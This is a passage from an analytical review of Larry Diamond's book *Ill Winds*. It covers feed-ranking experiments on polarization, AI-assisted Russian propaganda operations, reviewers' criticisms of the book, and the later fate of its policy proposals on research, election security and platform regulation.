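During the 2020 election, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran the first large tests of whether changing users' feeds changes their politics. In an experiment with about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one for three months. Users with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil content but more content from untrustworthy sources. Their polarization and political knowledge did not measurably change.

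Brendan Nyhan and colleagues tested the echo chamber idea on about 23,000 Facebook users by cutting posts from like-minded sources by roughly a third. This had no measurable effect on how users felt about the other party, how extreme their views were or whether they believed false claims.

These results, published in 2023, count against the idea that a platform could calm its users within months by changing a single setting. They are weaker evidence about what a decade of social media had already done. Meta also took emergency measures against misinformation around the election. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues showed in 2024 that these measures had temporarily made the ordinary ranked feed more trustworthy, so the comparison was with a version of Facebook that contained less misinformation than usual.

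A later experiment came closer to testing Diamond's specific complaint about outrage. In a study published in *Science* in November 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues recruited 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 presidential campaign. A browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. For ten days, it moved those posts down the feed for some users and up for others, without needing the company's permission.

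Users who saw less of this material became warmer towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and users who saw more became colder by a similar amount. Americans' feelings towards the other party had taken about three years to change by that much. Nobody knows whether the effect would last or grow beyond ten days. Still, the experiment shows that the order of posts can affect hostility, which the Meta studies had given reason to doubt.

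In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Germain Gauthier and colleagues reported a different effect on X. In 2023 they had assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a ranked or an unranked feed for seven weeks. People who switched to the ranked feed moved towards conservative positions, including on the war in Ukraine, but did not become more hostile to the other party. Switching the ranking off did not move people in the other direction. One reason may be that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts then stayed in their feeds. This could also help explain why turning off the ranking changed Meta's users so little.

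Together, the newer experiments support a moderate version of Diamond's argument. Ranking can make people somewhat more hostile or shift their opinions, depending on what it promotes. None of the experiments shows that ranking caused most of American polarization, which was growing long before Facebook existed.

### Propaganda written by machines

The Internet Research Agency needed dozens of people for its American operation, but generative AI has made such work much cheaper. One example is Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign that impersonates news organisations and universities. Researchers at Reset Tech and Check First reported in June 2025 that it had produced 587 separate pieces of content in the eight months to May, most of them with AI tools, compared with 230 in the year to June 2024.

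In one video, the campaign added a faked voice to real footage of a French university lecturer so that she appeared to urge Germans to riot and to vote for the far-right party Alternative for Germany. The campaign also emailed its forgeries to journalists and fact-checkers and asked them to investigate, apparently hoping that even a debunking would bring it an audience.

The researchers counted what the campaign produced and where it spread, but did not measure whether it changed anyone's opinion. Morgan Wack and colleagues came closer to measuring persuasion in a 2025 article in *PNAS Nexus* about DCWeekly, a website with Russian ties that posed as an American news outlet. In September 2023, the site began using a language model to rewrite other outlets' stories. Its daily output then more than doubled and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the new articles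 about as persuasive as the old ones.

That result is useful to the people running such a site, who get more propaganda of the same quality for less money. But survey participants read what researchers give them, and producing more propaganda does not by itself get other people to look at it. The Russian accounts of 2016 already produced far more posts than most voters ever saw.

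## What Diamond asked of governments and companies, and how reviewers responded

Most of the remedies Diamond proposed in 2019 had little to do with technology. They included ranked-choice voting, independent commissions to draw electoral districts, and a ban on the anonymous shell companies through which corrupt officials hide stolen money. On technology, he wanted the American government to spend more on research and protect the results better, and social media companies to take more responsibility for the content they carried. Reviews mention the book's proposals on online privacy, political transparency and moderation by platforms. His figures for research spending and his plan for 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, come from the Recode interview.

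### Competing with China

Diamond followed the recommendations of a January 2018 report by the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with technology companies. The report called for tighter limits on Chinese investment in the United States, closer monitoring of that investment, and more American research. The research matters because screening can stop Chinese investors from buying into promising companies but can't create such companies.

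Diamond told Recode that federal research spending had fallen from 3 percent of GDP to 0.7 percent, and that the report suggested at least 2 percent. The 3 percent figure is too high. Federal research spending peaked at just under 2 percent in the mid-1960s, during the race to the moon, so Diamond was asking for slightly more than the country spent then. In 2019, raising spending to 2 percent would have cost about $280 billion a year on top of the existing budget.

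Diamond thought the United States was "way behind" on 5G and would not catch up without a massive federal investment jointly with private companies. The government might even have to relax its rules on monopolies so those companies could grow large enough. Swisher objected that big technology companies had made the mess, and Diamond agreed this was an "agonizing double-edged sword". He was thinking of firms like the chip designer Qualcomm. A government could help Qualcomm and still restrain Facebook, but he gave no rule for deciding which companies deserve help.

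Diamond didn't want to shut out Chinese researchers. In his interview with The Diplomat, he acknowledged the "immense benefit" of scientific cooperation but asked for openness about motives and respect for intellectual property. He called his general policy "constructive vigilance", according to Stanford Magazine. It combined defence against technology theft with cooperation on climate change and care to avoid a military conflict.

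He also warned, largely for strategic reasons, against treating the contest as a "civilizational struggle" with the Russian and Chinese peoples. If Americans seem hostile to a whole society, he argued, its people will rally around Putin or Xi, which could lead to a new Cold War. He wanted Americans to expose those leaders' corruption openly and truthfully, without copying Russia's methods. He worried that some of Trump's supporters could slide into "McCarthyite ethnic stereotyping". That concern is hard to reconcile with some of the vigilance he wanted, because officials looking for stolen research may start with people with Chinese names.

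Diamond also opposed voting by phone because of the risk of hacking, and wanted a paper record of every vote so that officials could audit and recount any important election. In his talk to the Henry Jackson Society, he called for reviving the US Information Agency, which had put the American case to foreign audiences during the Cold War and closed in 1999.

### Vetting or censorship

When Swisher asked what people in the technology industry could do, Diamond said they had to "moderate and vet content much more aggressively". He hoped this would reduce polarization and give Russia less opportunity to "poison our social media atmosphere".

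Some ways of doing this require much less judgment about opinions than others. A company can remove an account for impersonation, whatever the account posts. It can also label a channel as state-owned or give data to outside researchers without deciding who is right. But changing the ranking affects which lawful posts people see, and vetting content means deciding which posts are acceptable.

The Publishers Weekly reviewer objected to that last power, describing Diamond's proposal as "censorship by social media platforms", and found it paradoxical that he called the "radical democratizing of information" a threat to democracy. Diamond again complains in the book about the lack of editors online. In 2010 he had admired that same lack of editors in the Chinese websites that spread the news of Sun Zhigang's death and the Kenyans who mapped violence by text message. Stricter filters might have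 stopped some of those reports as well as false ones.

"Censorship" is still a loaded word for what Diamond proposed. Platforms already decide which posts to promote, and the experiments on feeds suggest that these choices can affect users' hostility or opinions. Asking a company to choose differently is not the same as the state banning speech. But a few companies control so much of public debate that their mistakes can silence people almost as effectively as a ban.

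Diamond (2021) gave a better answer in *Rebooting Democracy* than he had given Swisher. The essay reviews Ronald Deibert's book *Reset*, whose explanation of the platforms' business model Diamond largely shares. Deibert's main principle is that citizens should restrain governments and governments should restrain companies, chiefly by limiting the personal data that either can collect and use. Diamond found this persuasive. He also reported Deibert's view that the United States should keep Section 230, the law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Without it, companies might delete lawful speech to avoid being sued.

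This approach reduces the companies' power without asking them to judge more speech. A company with less personal data can't tailor its feed as precisely to each user's anxieties. But it could still promote angry posts simply because they are popular, so privacy law would solve only part of the problem. Diamond called Deibert's programme "compelling, if still partial" and wanted more on regulating algorithms and challenging the companies' market dominance. He accepted, however, that it is hard to shrink Western companies while they compete with the Chinese state, a difficulty Swisher had raised.

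Francis Fukuyama, Diamond's Stanford colleague, warned more strongly about private power in *Making the Internet Safe for Democracy*, published in the same issue of the *Journal of Democracy*. He argued that the platforms' ability to "amplify or silence certain voices" on a scale that could change political outcomes was itself a grave threat. He wanted users to be able to choose outside companies, which he called middleware, to filter and rank their feeds. If he is right, telling Facebook to vet more aggressively gives more power to a company that already has too much.

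*Rebooting Democracy* also discussed a surveillance problem that screening Chinese investment would not address. More than five hundred companies sell surveillance tools, and most of the private contractors that help authoritarian governments pursue their critics are based in the West or began there. Saudi Arabia used spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group against Omar Abdulaziz, a dissident in frequent contact with the journalist Jamal Khashoggi before Khashoggi's murder. Deibert wanted democracies to restrict exports of such tools to authoritarian states and to accept outside oversight of their own use. Diamond supported the general approach but noted that the tools can help catch criminals, including people who stormed the US Capitol.

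### China's ambitions

Publishers Weekly also called the book an "overwrought jeremiad" and its case against Russia, China and Trump exaggerated. Gary J. Bass made a more specific version of this complaint in The New York Times. He admired Diamond as a "stalwart, persuasive champion for democracy" and thought several of his proposals sensible, but he thought Diamond needed to argue harder for his claims that Beijing wants "hegemony over all of Asia and the Pacific" and means to become the world's leading power this century. Bass wrote that China had not fought a real war since 1979 and that a drive for hegemony would bring it into confrontation with Japan, India and other strong neighbours.

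Bass also disliked the book's worst-case scenario, in which NATO and the European Union might collapse and Russia might build a new empire. He pointed out that Diamond himself says elsewhere in the book that dictatorships misjudge, overreach and provoke resistance.

Twelve days after that review appeared, Diamond told the Henry Jackson Society that China's aim was "unambiguously" to control the Indo-Pacific region. He cited the artificial islands it had built and armed in the South China Sea, and the $10 billion a year it spent on state media and propaganda. As an example of China using debt to gain territory, he cited Hambantota, a Sri Lankan port that a Chinese company holds on a 99-year lease. The islands are good evidence of military ambition in those waters. Hambantota is weaker evidence, because Sri Lanka owed far more to other lenders and used the lease mainly to raise cash.

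Diamond could have defended most of his technology proposals more simply by pointing out that they don't depend on China seeking hegemony. Paper ballots, research funding and checks on foreign investors would be worth having even if China only wanted to steal designs and silence critics. The military build-up that Bass said the book recommends is harder to justify without the claim about hegemony.

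As for alarmism, Diamond insisted in London that *Ill Winds* is "not a pessimistic book", because authoritarian governments are corrupt and their legitimacy rests only on their performance. He had also told Vick that the situation was "not the 1930s". These qualifications are reasonable, but they add no support for the hegemony claim.

### Foreign powers or elected leaders

Joshua Kurlantzick of the Council on Foreign Relations raised the most important objection, in Washington Monthly. He thought Diamond misplaced the blame by calling the growing power and initiative of China and Russia the "most threatening feature of the current global order".

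Kurlantzick compared two elections held in 2018. In Cambodia, China allegedly used state media and hacking to help Prime Minister Hun Sen, who won easily. In Malaysia, Chinese diplomats attended the governing coalition's campaign events, and Beijing reportedly pressed other countries to stop investigating a huge fraud involving the government. Malaysians resented the interference and the terms of Chinese-backed projects, such as a railway that would have left the country deep in debt. The opposition campaigned against Prime Minister Najib Razak's closeness to China and won. Kurlantzick also noted that Chinese meddling had led Australia to pass tough laws on foreign interference.

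Diamond told his London audience that Najib's coalition had lost largely because of its "staggering corruption", especially the scandal at 1MDB, a state investment fund. This explanation makes Malaysia a less clear case of meddling that backfired, but it also suggests that a government's own record can matter more to voters than Chinese support, which is close to Kurlantzick's point. By January 2020, Diamond doubted that Malaysia had broken with its old politics enough to count as an electoral democracy. Still, he accepted that China provokes resistance, and hoped that fear of Chinese domination would give democracies some leverage in Southeast Asia.

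Kurlantzick also argued that elected illiberal leaders, such as Rodrigo Duterte in the Philippines, Jair Bolsonaro in Brazil and Narendra Modi in India, had recently done at least as much damage as Beijing or Moscow. They win free elections and then weaken courts, newspapers and opposition parties. Other politicians copy them, whereas nobody wants to copy Russia's development model.

The book pays more attention to domestic threats than this criticism suggests. Jens Kruse, who reviewed it for theOrcasonian, a local news site in Washington State, quoted its statement that people who kill a democracy from inside are often "aided and abetted by foes on the outside". He also quoted a passage that calls containing Trump "the paramount challenge" for American democracy and doesn't mention foreign governments.

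In his January 2020 essay, Diamond moved closer to Kurlantzick's view. He wrote that "one force", populism, had driven much of the momentum against democracy. Between 2009 and 2019, 18 percent of democracies failed, up from under 11 percent in each of the two previous eleven-year periods. His examples are mostly elected leaders who took over the institutions meant to check them. In Benin, President Patrice Talon shut opposition newspapers and changed the electoral rules so that his opponents could hardly compete.

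The essay also explains how foreign powers can contribute without causing any of this directly. After the Cold War, rulers of poor countries knew that Western aid and investment depended partly on holding free elections and tolerating critics. Once China offered loans and infrastructure without those conditions, rulers had an alternative, and Western governments became more reluctant to criticise them. Kurlantzick is right that a country's own leaders usually do the damage, but, as Diamond argues, they are harder to stop when a rich foreign government will support them.

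Other reviewers were friendlier. Kirkus called the book "a potent mix of theory and practice". In *Peace Magazine*, John Bacher called it superb and was most interested in the chapter on kleptocracy.

Hardly any of the reviewers discussed AI or surveillance. Bass described China's cameras and facial recognition in his opening paragraph but did not assess what Diamond says about them. Bacher approved of the chapter on social media, but only in a single clause. Kurlantzick mentioned online privacy in a list of reforms, while Kirkus and Kruse did not discuss surveillance. The charge of exaggeration was therefore mostly about geopolitics and Trump, and reviewers did little to criticize or support Diamond's claims about surveillance.

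### What became of the proposals

Congress tightened the screening of foreign investment in August 2018, ten months before the book came out. Diamond told The Diplomat that the Defense Innovation Unit's report had helped persuade Congress to do so.

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided about $52 billion for the semiconductor industry, mostly to build factories. It also authorised large increases in research budgets, but Congress then failed to provide much of that money. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half. Congress rejected a cut of that size, but federal research spending is still far below 2 percent of GDP. The government also did not make the massive investment in 5G that Diamond wanted. It left the networks to private companies and paid small carriers to remove Huawei equipment.

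Diamond's warning about ethnic stereotyping proved apt. The Justice Department began its China Initiative in 2018 as a campaign against economic espionage, and under it prosecuted academics, many of them of Chinese descent, for failing to disclose ties to China. Several cases collapsed, and in 2022 the department ended the programme and acknowledged that it had created a perception of bias.

Election security improved. Congress approved $425 million for it in December 2019, and by 2024 nearly all American votes had a paper record. Voters rejected ranked-choice voting in Massachusetts in 2020 and in Colorado, Idaho, Nevada and Oregon in 2024. A 2021 law required many companies to tell the Treasury who owned them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies. Diamond had also asked for an information campaign, but that same month Trump ordered deep cuts to the agency that runs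 Voice of America.

National privacy bills stalled in Congress in 2022 and 2024, though about twenty states passed their own laws. The US government blacklisted the spyware maker NSO Group in 2021 and restricted its own use of spyware in 2023.

The platforms at first moved toward what Diamond asked for, then reversed course. By 2020 Facebook and Twitter were removing networks of fake accounts and labelling state media. After Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company dropped those labels and ended researchers' free access to its data. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which researchers used to track what was spreading on Facebook. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and began replacing it with notes written by users. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the old system had produced too much censorship, the same objection Publishers Weekly had raised.

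By then Diamond's emphasis had shifted towards children. In a 2025 interview with the Hoover Institution, he said nobody should have a social media account before "at least age sixteen". Australia began enforcing that age limit in December 2025.

The European Union went furthest in regulating the platforms. Its Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023, requires them to assess and reduce risks to elections, keep a public record of advertisements and give approved researchers access to data. They must also offer a feed not based on profiling the user. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first penalty under the act, partly for failing to meet the requirements on advertising records and researchers' access.

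Diamond had not expected other states to act decisively without American leadership, but the Europeans acted on their own, and the American government tried to stop them. Later that month the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the act, from entering the United States, accusing him of pressing American platforms to censor Americans.
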